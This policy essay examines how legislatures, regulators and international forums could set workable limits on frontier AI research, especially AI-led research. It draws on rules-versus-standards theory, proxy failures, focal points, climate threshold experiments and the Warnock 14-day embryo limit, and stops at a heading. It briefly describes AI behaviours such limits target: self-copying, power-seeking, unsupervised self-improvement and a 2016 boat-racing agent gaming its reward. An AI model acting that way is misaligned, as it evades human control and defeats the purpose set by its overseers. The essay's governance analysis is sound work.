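# How public bodies can set clear limits on contested frontier AI research

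## What a public limit on AI research is

A public limit on AI research is a rule, set by a public body, that restricts what AI developers may build or how they may build it. The limits discussed here apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the research that produces them. Other sciences have had such limits for decades. British law, for example, has since 1990 forbidden researchers to keep a human embryo growing in the laboratory past 14 days. AI has few comparable rules. In December 2026, demand for them comes largely from AI systems now doing a substantial part of the research that leads to the next AI systems.

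Most of the figures come from the companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed three public measures of the trend in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from about 1% early in the year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. "Leads" is the second-highest step on the six-step scale described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic placed none of its work on the top step, where no human takes part. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) complete 46% of OpenAI's research tasks lasting two to four hours,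 though the company still calls humans central to the work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to providing an outside check. Its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, according to a summary that Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK, sent to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic broadly agrees, White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Politicians are discussing limits because of the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement.

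Public calls to limit AI propose different kinds of limit. Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants nations to unite behind the principle that humans always retain control of AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. A Labour MP, Alex Sobel, has a bill to ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The bill instead defines it as "a system that could disempower state authorities", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a speed limit. Some of this is real disagreement about how much to permit, but much of it comes from people trying to limit different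 things.

### What a limit can attach to

The most familiar kind of limit applies to a use of AI. The European Union's AI Act bans public social scoring, so the software may exist but nobody may deploy it for that purpose. A limit can also apply to a system's behaviour, regardless of who is using it or why. For example, a limit might forbid an AI agent from copying itself onto another computer, even if a copy would help with the job. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a 2025 article by members of its council on AI, uses this distinction to argue that governments usually police uses afterwards, with penalties, but for behaviours can also require safe design before release.

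A capability is what a model could do if someone asked, whether or not anyone has. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), covers both behaviour and capability. Under it, no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power", which is a behaviour, or "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious losses, which is a capability. This small difference in wording changes an inspector's job, because actions leave traces that someone can look for, while an ability may leave none until a tester works hard to bring it out, which is the purpose of a capability evaluation.

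Development activities, such as a large training run or the use of AI to automate AI research, are further back still. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a possible international agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier capabilities research but could keep serving their existing models. The agreement would also control AI chips, which are an input to development. Other inputs include data and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (measured in FLOP). The paper proposes restricting research as well as chips because better algorithms also drive progress.

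The same concern can lead to a rule at any of these points. A legislature worried about AI-designed weapons could punish the person who uses a model to design one, require models to refuse such requests, forbid models capable of helping, or restrict training on weapons data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions the last option for military models, but notes that small-scale AI may be enough for a narrow application and so escape a rule written for large systems.

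Governments have so far preferred to limit how AI is used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that prohibitions in those jurisdictions mostly concern uses of general-purpose AI, and that about half of those use bans are in binding law. The international debate on red lines, by contrast, is largely about capabilities. Neither type of limit fits automated AI research very well. A model that a company keeps for its own researchers may never reach the market, where use bans and release tests apply. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of the 25 AI researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their strongest coding and research systems for internal use.

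### Rules, standards, red lines, thresholds and proxies

A bright-line rule is fixed in advance and depends on one easily checked fact, such as a number of days. A standard, such as "reasonable safeguards", requires judgement in each case. Another standard is "meaningful uplift", the phrase companies use for the help a model might give to someone making a biological weapon. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, accept that this phrase identifies the right danger but find it too vague to enforce consistently. Bright-line rules tend to be legible, meaning that a non-specialist can state them correctly and an outsider can check them. "No superintelligence" is only half legible, because anyone can repeat it but outsiders cannot check it until there is an agreed test.

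A red line forbids something outright, whatever the expected benefit. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy site, uses the term in a similar way, for "non-negotiable prohibitions". Others use it more loosely. Field and colleagues told their interviewees that a red line was a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, which could be an emergency meeting rather than a ban. A measured level at which a duty, a review or a ban begins is better called a threshold. The commitments that governments made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 concern thresholds, because they cover levels of risk that developers may pass only with effective mitigation. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) recommends several thresholds for different purposes, perhaps one for closer scrutiny and another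 for pausing development.

To make a vague prohibition precise, the OECD.AI article suggests marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Its hard example is power-seeking, which it tentatively defines as an action that leaves the system with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". Read literally, this might cover an agent that installs a useful piece of software, and deciding what counts as "substantially" still takes judgement. The article regards self-replication as easier because copying is an identifiable event. But its version of that limit also covers a system improving itself without human approval. At Anthropic, humans supervise the research that Claude leads, so an inspector who applied the limit literally could find no breach even while AI roughly doubled the pace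 of the work.

Rule-makers who cannot measure a harm directly use a proxy. The best-known proxy in AI is training compute. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a newer candidate, perplexity, as a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, and lower scores mean better prediction. On a logarithmic scale, the scores of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then below 0.8, where striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the score covers only the first stage of training. It barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on perplexity would have missed most of the progress in that period, which came from later stages of training.

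### Who can set a limit

A committee of inquiry can take evidence and recommend a position, but it cannot make law, and its advice is only as good as the evidence it obtains. The House of Commons business and science committee, a standing body rather than an inquiry, has had difficulty obtaining evidence from Anthropic. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked the company for METR's full report, from which it had removed confidential material. White refused for Anthropic on 4 December, saying the material could speed up other developers, but conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

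A legislature can forbid research and punish violations, which a committee cannot. Its laws normally apply only within its borders, and it has to word a prohibition so that a court can apply it. It is not obvious how a judge would decide whether an unfinished model "could disempower state authorities". A licensing regulator deals with cases one at a time. It can inspect a laboratory, attach conditions and withdraw permission, but it needs a boundary from the legislature and something to assess. The OECD.AI article takes nuclear power as its model, where operators must prove very low failure probabilities before they start. It considers whether developers of today's language models could give comparable proof and concludes that "probably they cannot". If so, a regulator that insisted on proof would have to refuse every application, and the licensing scheme would in effect be a moratorium,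 or temporary halt.

Technical institutes supply facts. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release and briefs policymakers, but the government stressed on publishing the institute's first trends report that it was not intended to make policy recommendations. Peter Kyle, the minister who gave the institute its present name, described its staff as scientists, "not politicians – nor should they be", in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. The institute plans to draft voluntary industry standards, which moves it a little closer to rule-making. For now, developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits, as Inc. Russia reported from the institute's letter to Burnham of 30 November.

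International forums can produce wording that applies in many countries at once. Burnham hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. None of the compact's four proposed guardrails has a measurable boundary yet. Any G20 member can also decline it, and President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

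### Seven questions for any limit

A limit is workable if people can state, check and enforce it without an unacceptable burden. It is durable if it stays in place when keeping it becomes burdensome, or changes only through a recognised procedure. Seven questions help test whether a proposed limit is workable and durable, though evidence is needed to determine whether all seven matter.

1. Can outsiders tell when someone has crossed it? Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has probably passed it, in a comment quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's range for the speed-up runs from about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its evaluators found most informative, as they disclosed in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration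 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public is poorly placed to say who is right.

2. Does it track what people fear? A forecaster whom Field and colleagues interviewed put the difficulty well: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the feared explosion of AI progress. Jackson and colleagues give a reason. A capability is a source of risk, and the harm also depends on who uses it and on how well the targets defend themselves. This question and the one before it will often pull in opposite directions.

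3. Does it leave enough valuable work permitted? One researcher in the interviews thought that society might reach a milestone such as automated AI research and find it "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have given up progress for nothing.

4. Can some body license, inspect and punish? Only about half of the use bans in the middle-power study name any means of detection. A researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that verifying compliance with red lines would be "a nightmare".

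5. Do people who lost the argument accept how it was settled? Some will think any limit foolish, and others will think anything short of a halt reckless. The interviewed researchers were split on red lines, yet almost all favoured measures for transparency, so agreement on what to disclose may come sooner than agreement on what to forbid.

6. Does it bind everyone able to cross it? More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", as quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

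7. Is there a known way to change it? *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a council that would judge when safety research had advanced far enough to relax the restrictions. It also considers a published list of problems, on the pattern of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, whose solution would provide a foundation for safe AI development.

Published criteria for good red lines only partly overlap with these questions. The World Economic Forum article lists clarity (a well-defined and measurable behaviour), obvious unacceptability, and universality across contexts, places and times. Its contributors admit that some of their own examples fall short. For instance, whether a model has given effective advice on weapons depends on what the user already knows and intends. The OECD.AI article adds proof of compliance in advance. *Survey on thresholds for advanced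 AI systems* calls for verification by outsiders and enforcement by governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) listed a link to a plausible threat as its first criterion for "tripwires", capabilities that should trigger new safeguards.

The Forum's requirement of obvious unacceptability avoids the fifth question, because when everyone already agrees, there are no losers to reconcile. This may work for a program that copies itself across the internet, but it helps much less with a company that uses its own model to write better training code, which many competent people regard as ordinary engineering. A line meant to hold at all times raises a separate difficulty, because it leaves no obvious place for a procedure to move it.

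## Theory and laboratory experiments on clear limits

The legal economist Louis Kaplow argues in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ only in whether their content is decided before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because the number is set before anyone drives, while a duty to drive safely is a standard because a court decides what safety required only after a crash.

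Rules usually cost more to write than standards, because somebody has to research cases that have not happened yet. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to obey has to guess what a court will decide, and the court then has to do the research in each case. Which is cheaper therefore depends on how often the law will apply. If fixing the content in advance costs F, applying the finished rule costs r per case, and applying a standard costs s per case, then over n cases the rule is cheaper when F + nr < ns, or n > F/(s − r). For example, if the research costs £10 million and each use of the rule saves £100,000, the rule is cheaper once it has been applied in more than 100 cases.

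By this measure, frontier AI seems poorly suited to rules. Only a few companies can attempt the largest training runs, and one year's runs may have little in common with the next year's, so a regulator could put a lot of work into a rule it seldom used. But Kaplow also considers what people do before any case reaches court. They are more likely to follow the law when they can easily learn what it requires. Under a standard, a developer may learn only after an accident that its safeguards were unreasonable. That is tolerable when damages can repair the harm, but much less so for the harms that advocates of AI red lines want to prevent.

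Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A ten-page schedule with exceptions and a one-line ban are both rules if the legislature fixes them in advance. Some complaints that rules are crude apply only to short rules, and a longer one might fit its purpose better. But longer rules are harder to understand, and few members of the public could state a ten-page schedule correctly.

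### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 AI research projects start in a year and 40 of them are dangerous. These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented. The regulator cannot tell directly which projects are dangerous, so it bans every project above a certain size. The ban covers 30 dangerous projects and 100 safe ones. The other ten dangerous projects are small and go ahead. Checking size is easy and costs £1 million in total.

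The regulator then tries reviewing every project on its merits, which costs £200,000 per review. Its reviewers recognise nine in ten of the dangerous projects and wrongly refuse one in twenty of the safe ones, so they allow 4 dangerous projects and block 48 safe ones. A third option is to use size only to decide which projects need a review. To compare the three options, suppose each dangerous project that goes ahead does £50 million of harm and each safe project blocked would have been worth £2 million.

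| | Dangerous projects missed | Safe projects blocked | Cost of checking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above the line | 10 | 100 | £1m | £701m |
| Review of every project | 4 | 48 | £200m | £496m |
| Review above the line only | 13 | 5 | £27m | £687m |

Reviewing everything costs £205 million less than the ban, but modest changes to the assumptions reverse the result. The ban is cheaper if a review costs more than £405,000, or if the reviewers miss nine dangerous projects instead of four, which could easily happen if they depend on developers for their information. The ban is also cheaper if each missed project causes less than about £16 million of harm. Above that, the advantage of review grows with the harm, because in this example the reviewers let fewer dangerous projects through than the ban does. At £10 billion per project, the first column of the table determines almost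 the whole result, and the mixed scheme looks worst, since a dangerous project can escape it either by being small or by deceiving a reviewer.

The table also assumes that developers do not react. A published limit on size gives them a reason to keep a project just below it. If developers shrank five of the large dangerous projects in this way without making them safer, the ban would miss 15 projects and its cost would rise by £250 million.

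### How a proxy comes apart from its purpose

Law has a long record of such failures. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, analyses them with an idea from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers wanted an AI agent to win a boat-racing game, but they rewarded it for points, which were easier to measure. The agent scored more by circling to collect the same bonuses, crashing as it went, and never finished the course. A law can fail in the same way when its wording differs from its purpose and its effect in practice differs from both.

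The paper's simplest example is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's imaginary rule "no vehicles in the park." If the purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is overinclusive, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. If the purpose is to stop loud music, the rule is underinclusive, because people can carry speakers in by hand. A rule with either fault can still be useful. The 55-mile-per-hour speed limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is far easier to follow and enforce than a duty to drive safely.

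Some proxies are wrong from the start, and others become wrong because they depend on a forecast that fails. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace the definition. In 1992, the US Congress expected digital tape recorders to become the normal way to copy music at home, so it wrote a detailed royalty scheme around them and left out computer hard drives. These recorders never caught on. Less than six years later, record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, and the court held that the Act did not cover it.

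A capable opponent can also look for gaps in a clear limit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade the superpowers to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing one circuit. It did not count as "in orbit" under the treaty, yet it could approach the United States from a direction that the American warning system did not cover. In 1979 the Soviets agreed to ban such missiles.

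The closest case to AI is the US government's restriction of supercomputer exports in the 1990s. The government defined supercomputers by the number of operations they could perform per second, and in 1991 the limit was 195 million. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, eventually to 85 billion, more than 400 times the 1991 figure. By then buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could achieve the purpose of the controls, but the government kept this kind of limit until 2006. Limits on training compute, the usual proxy in AI law, could become outdated in a similar way as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve.

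These cases show how proxies fail, but they provide little evidence of how often. The paper uses them as illustrations and does not count the technology rules that worked. Its evidence for remedies is also thin. It recommends writing the purpose into the law so that a court can interpret the proxy according to that purpose, but acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work. It also recommends periodic reviews, which agencies often treat as a formality. Its best example of rapid revision is the US control on AI chips. After the first restrictions in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and sold the new versions in China. The government banned those as well in October 2023, with less than a week's notice. The revision took effect quickly once officials had decided on it, but it came a year after the original rule.

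Replacing one failed measure with another may not be enough. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues for oversight that can detect when its own measures are losing accuracy and reform them. However, if officials raise a numerical limit whenever it starts to constrain developers, it soon stops looking like a limit, and developers have good reason to plan for the next increase.

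### Why a conspicuous line can hold

The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why some boundaries resist this pressure. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had arranged neither and could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and most chose noon. Neither choice was better in itself, but each person expected the other to choose it for the same reason. A conspicuous solution like this is now called a focal point.

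Schelling applied the idea to restraint between enemies. Two armies can keep to a limit of "no poison gas" without discussing it, whereas "only a little gas" requires them to agree on how much, where and against whom, and each will suspect the other of choosing the answers that suit it. A limit at some point on a smooth scale is also hard to defend. If rivals have agreed to stop at 20, the case for allowing 21 is nearly as good, and whoever concedes 21 has no obvious reason to refuse 22. Each side can foresee this, so neither expects the other to hold at 20, and that expectation helps to undermine the limit. The parties can expect each other to stop at a conspicuous break, even if it marks no special change in nature. This may be part of the appeal of a round 14 days for embryo research.

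Limits on automated AI research can be of either kind. If AI could lead no more than 30% of a company's research, people could ask why 31% is worse, and the answer would depend on how the company counts. A requirement that a human supervise every piece of research has a natural stopping place, because the next step is research with no human supervision. That makes it a much better focal point, though it would not slow supervised research.

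A conspicuous limit also works only among parties that would rather stop together than not stop. The two people in New York can coordinate because they both want to meet. If a developer gains by crossing a line whatever the others do, making the line clearer will not stop it. It needs another reason to hold back, which could be fear of the consequences of crossing.

### The threshold game

Climate negotiators have often hoped that fear of disaster would make countries restrain themselves where treaties had failed. Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) tests this hope with a mathematical model. Countries in the model decide separately how far to restrain themselves, and all suffer a loss if their combined restraint is too small to avoid a danger point. Whether fear of that loss is enough depends on whether they know where the danger point is.

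In the laboratory version, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economist Barrett and his colleague Astrid Dannenberg put ten players in a group and let each buy up to 20 poker chips, which stood for restraint. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15.

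Suppose the other nine players have bought 15 chips each, 135 in all. The tenth can complete the total by buying 15 as well, at a cost of €6. Buying none would save the €6 but lose the €15, along with €0.75 in small payments, so even a selfish player would buy. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing course alone. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because one player's 20 chips are too few to prevent the loss if nobody else buys any. The players need to coordinate on the better equilibrium, and talking usually helps. In an earlier game by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, players could not communicate, and only five of ten groups avoided the loss.

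Now suppose the danger point could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Cheap chips alone take the group only to the bottom of that range. Each further chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. For the player who buys it, that is worth a hundredth of €15, or €0.15, and the small payment of €0.05 brings the total to €0.20. The chip costs €1, so the player keeps the money. All ten players together would gain €2 from the same chip, so the group would do best to buy all 200. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if everyone had contributed.

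If the danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width R, and crossing it costs each player X, one more unit of restraint is worth about X/R to the player who makes it. Each unit also brings that player a small direct benefit b and costs c, so it is worthwhile only if X/R + b is at least c. Restraint can therefore hold as long as R is no more than X/(c − b). With the laboratory numbers, this limit is 15 divided by 0.95, or 15.8 chips. The theory predicts that players will cooperate if the range is narrower than this and that cooperation will collapse if it is wider.

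In Barrett's own model, the cost of restraint rises with effort, so that q units cost a country cq²/2. Each unit by any country brings every country a benefit b. Left to itself, a country would choose b/c units. If N countries must together reach a known danger point T, each one's share is T/N, and doing that share instead of b/c leaves a country worse off by (c/2)(T/N − b/c)². Restraint is an equilibrium if the loss X from falling short of T is at least this amount. With 20 countries, b and c both equal to 1, and T equal to 600, each country's share is 30 units and X must be at least 420.5.

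If the danger point could lie anywhere from 550 to 650, safety requires 650 units, or 32.5 from each country. The last unit costs a country 32.5 and brings it a direct benefit of 1. The reduction in risk, worth X/100, must cover the remaining 31.5, so X has to be about 3,150. For the countries as a group, complete safety is worth its cost once X reaches 78. Uncertainty therefore raises the loss needed to keep each country contributing its share more than sevenfold, but hardly changes the group's reasons for restraint.

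Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be has no such effect in the model, because players who care about average outcomes use the average loss in place of X. Much public argument about AI concerns the size of the possible harm, from serious accidents to human extinction. By Barrett's reasoning, agreement on the size of the harm would help cooperation less than agreement on where the danger starts, and nobody can yet name the point at which AI-led research would run out of control. Poor measurement adds to the uncertainty. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is so broad that even if the danger point were known to be twice the old speed, the company would not know whether it had passed it.

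### What happened in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment involved 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in 40 groups of ten. Each student received €11 to buy chips and another €20 that could not be spent on chips but could cover a loss. The players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, both nonbinding, before making their real choices. Ten groups knew both the danger point and the loss, and eight of them avoided disaster. Another ten knew the danger point but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided disaster. The other 20 groups faced a danger point somewhere between 100 and 200, and none avoided disaster. Four of them reduced the risk slightly, to between 80% and 93%, but all four still failed when a spinning wheel set the danger point.

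The students facing an uncertain danger point proposed an average target of 166 chips, compared with 152 among those who knew the danger point was 150 and the loss €15. But they then bought 77 chips per group, about half as many as the better-informed groups. Questionnaire answers suggest that many used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. Strong public support for a limit may therefore be a poor guide to how people will behave under it, particularly if the danger is hard to locate.

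The experiment also provides a little evidence on focal points. Where the danger point was known, at least half the students bought 15 chips, an equal share of 150. But 15 was also the fair and sensible choice, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number's prominence.

A second experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), looked for the dividing line at 15.8 chips. It involved 500 students in 50 groups of ten, with the same prices and a loss of €15. Only the range of possible danger points varied. The second column of the table shows how much one more chip within the range was worth to its buyer. Where the danger point was known, it shows how much the chip that completed the total was worth to its buyer. An expensive chip cost €1.

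| Danger point (chips) | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The collapse comes between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicts. Even on the favourable side, most groups facing a small uncertainty left some risk of disaster, and the other six in the second row had at least a 30% chance of escaping it. The theory was less accurate about what happens after the collapse. It predicts that players on the wrong side will buy nothing, but many bought their ten cheap chips. The two studies also provide less independent evidence than their numbers suggest. Their results for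 the known danger point and for the widest range match exactly, including the share of kept pledges, so the second study appears to include groups from the first.

Players in both experiments made a single decision, without first seeing whether a rival kept or broke a promise. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) removed that limitation in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia to play in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player began with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If the group's contributions fell short of the danger point, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the danger point was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, but an unexpected warning halfway through narrowed the range for some of them.

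Large uncertainty again undermined cooperation, and a warning that placed the danger point between $84 and $156 did not restore it. A warning with a narrower range, $108 to $132, increased contributions and made disaster less likely, but not reliably. That range extends 10% either side of its midpoint, as does the range of 135 to 165 chips at which every Magdeburg group had failed. There is therefore no single percentage of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. The stakes, the cost of restraint and the chance to learn from earlier rounds all seem to matter.

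A danger point can be better than none even when its location is very uncertain. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which players contributed more when they knew a danger point existed somewhere than when the game had none. They also describe an experiment in which requiring groups to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game modestly improved their chances of reaching the final target. Contributions fell sharply after groups passed the intermediate target, but later rose again.

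### Natural danger points and chosen lines

Student games leave out much of what makes AI hard to limit. The players are equals, while AI developers differ greatly in resources and in how close they are to the frontier. The players in Magdeburg risked the price of a few meals, and nobody could win a market or a war by passing the danger point first. Their restraint also added up, so one player could make up for another's shortfall. If a single company could set off runaway self-improvement, extra caution by its rivals would not compensate for it. The players also knew the odds, which nobody does for AI. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that the earlier threshold experiments gave people a known probability distribution.

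The largest difference is in how the limit is enforced. In the games, crossing the danger point directly causes the loss, and no player can persuade the experimenter to waive it. Barrett describes nature as the enforcer of such an agreement. A legislature that bans AI research without human supervision chooses the limit itself, and crossing it may cause no immediate harm. Any deterrent has to come from people, who may miss the breach or choose to forgive it. Barrett jokes that countries could solve the climate problem with a doomsday machine set to go off at a specified level of greenhouse gases.

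Penalties can have some of the same effect as a known danger point, and the game's payoffs suggest that attaching them to a clear rule helps. If a regulator fined every player €15 whenever the group bought fewer than 150 chips, the incentives would be the same as with a known danger point. If the law instead required a "reasonable" total, and the players thought a court might set it anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip would save its buyer only €0.15 in expected fines, and the group would be back in the prisoners' dilemma. This is an inference from the model, since the experiments varied where the harm began but not how clearly a law was worded. Vague wording could also lead a cautious company to stay well clear of anything a court might call unreasonable, while a company eager to proceed might read the same words in its own favour.

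A clear rule still does little without detection. If the regulator caught one breach in ten, the expected fine would fall from €15 to €1.50, while the five expensive chips in an equal share cost €5. Barrett and Dannenberg look to treaties that changed the incentives by other means. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Once the loss of trade exceeded the gain from staying out, each country wanted to join as long as it expected the others to. This incentive didn't depend on knowing the exact point at which the ozone layer would fail.

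Governments often present a limit they chose as if it were a scientific finding. In 2009 the Copenhagen Accord attributed its 2°C limit on global warming to "the scientific view". Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators wanted a limit from science because a political one would not have been credible. But according to Hurlstone and colleagues there is no scientific view that danger begins at 2°C, and within a year negotiators were discussing 1.5°C instead. An AI limit defended in the same way could lose credibility the first time a developer crossed it and no harm followed. Its supporters could defend it more easily if they said from the start that it was a place to stop while the danger point remained unknown, and that compliance would depend on inspection and penalties.

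## Case history: how the Warnock committee set the 14-day limit on embryo research

The Warnock Committee recommended Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research in its *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984). Its members conceded that biology offered no single stage at which scientists ought to stop growing an embryo in the laboratory, but they wanted a precise limit "in order to allay public anxiety". Parliament made the limit law in 1990.

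Much of the evidence about how the committee chose the 14-day limit comes from government files that surfaced in January 2016. In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019), the sociologist Sarah Franklin used these files to reconstruct the committee's meetings. The files are incomplete, and a paper that may have shaped the decision is missing.

### The first IVF baby and the American report

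In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means joining an egg and sperm outside the body and transferring the embryo to a woman's uterus. The first child conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in Oldham in July 1978. IVF gave infertile couples new hope. It also left doctors with spare embryos and allowed scientists to experiment on the earliest stages of human life. Many people who welcomed the birth were uneasy about the experiments.

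The Ethics Advisory Board of the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) was the first official body to propose a 14-day limit. Under federal rules, HEW could not fund IVF research until the board had given its advice. The US government had made no new grants for this research since August 1975, and without the money the work had almost stopped, according to Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research*. The board had just agreed to review one application when Louise Brown was born, and HEW's secretary then asked it to consider IVF as a whole. The board's thirteen members included doctors, lawyers, two ethicists and a department-store executive. They held eleven public hearings and received more than 2,000 pieces of correspondence, according to the board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979).

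The board held that an embryo deserves "profound respect" but not necessarily the full rights of a person. It accepted research on embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation, according to a later account from the National Academies. Implantation, when the embryo attaches itself to the uterus, begins on about the sixth day and finishes between the eleventh and the thirteenth, so the limit falls just after it ends. Christianity Today was therefore slightly wrong to describe the limit as the period before implantation.

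### Sixteen members and a divided public

The British government set up its own inquiry in July 1982 and appointed sixteen people, with Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher, as chair. Six members were doctors, including two obstetricians, a neurologist and a psychiatrist. The others were three lawyers, two social workers, a theologian, the chairman of a health authority, the director of a trust in Devon, and Anne McLaren, a biologist who ran the Medical Research Council's unit on mammalian development. Only McLaren studied embryos professionally, and the government invited her after another scientist, Walter Bodmer, could not accept.

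Abortion was the chair's main political difficulty. Anti-abortion campaigners also opposed IVF, and some saw a new law on embryos as a chance to overturn the Abortion Act of 1967. The committee treated abortion as outside its remit, but it still had to consider the same moral question of what people owe to an embryo.

Nearly 300 organisations and specialists sent evidence, and the public sent another 695 letters and submissions. In *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (2015), the legal scholar Natasha Hammond-Browning found that of 97 submissions on embryo research from organisations, 33 supported it, 36 opposed it and 28 were unclear. The opponents included churches, the law faculty at Southampton, which wanted a ban, and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which objected that an embryo cannot consent. Supporters mostly asked for conditions, and many of them wanted a time limit but disagreed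 about where it should fall.

| Proposed stopping point | Reason | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| About day 6 | Implantation begins | Several groups |
| Days 11 to 13 | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| Day 14 | Not stated in the committee's report | British Medical Association |
| Day 17 | Early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
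| A few days before day 22 or 23 | The tube that becomes the spinal cord begins to close, so an earlier embryo cannot feel pain | People who judged research by its balance of pleasure and pain |

### From a landmark to a number

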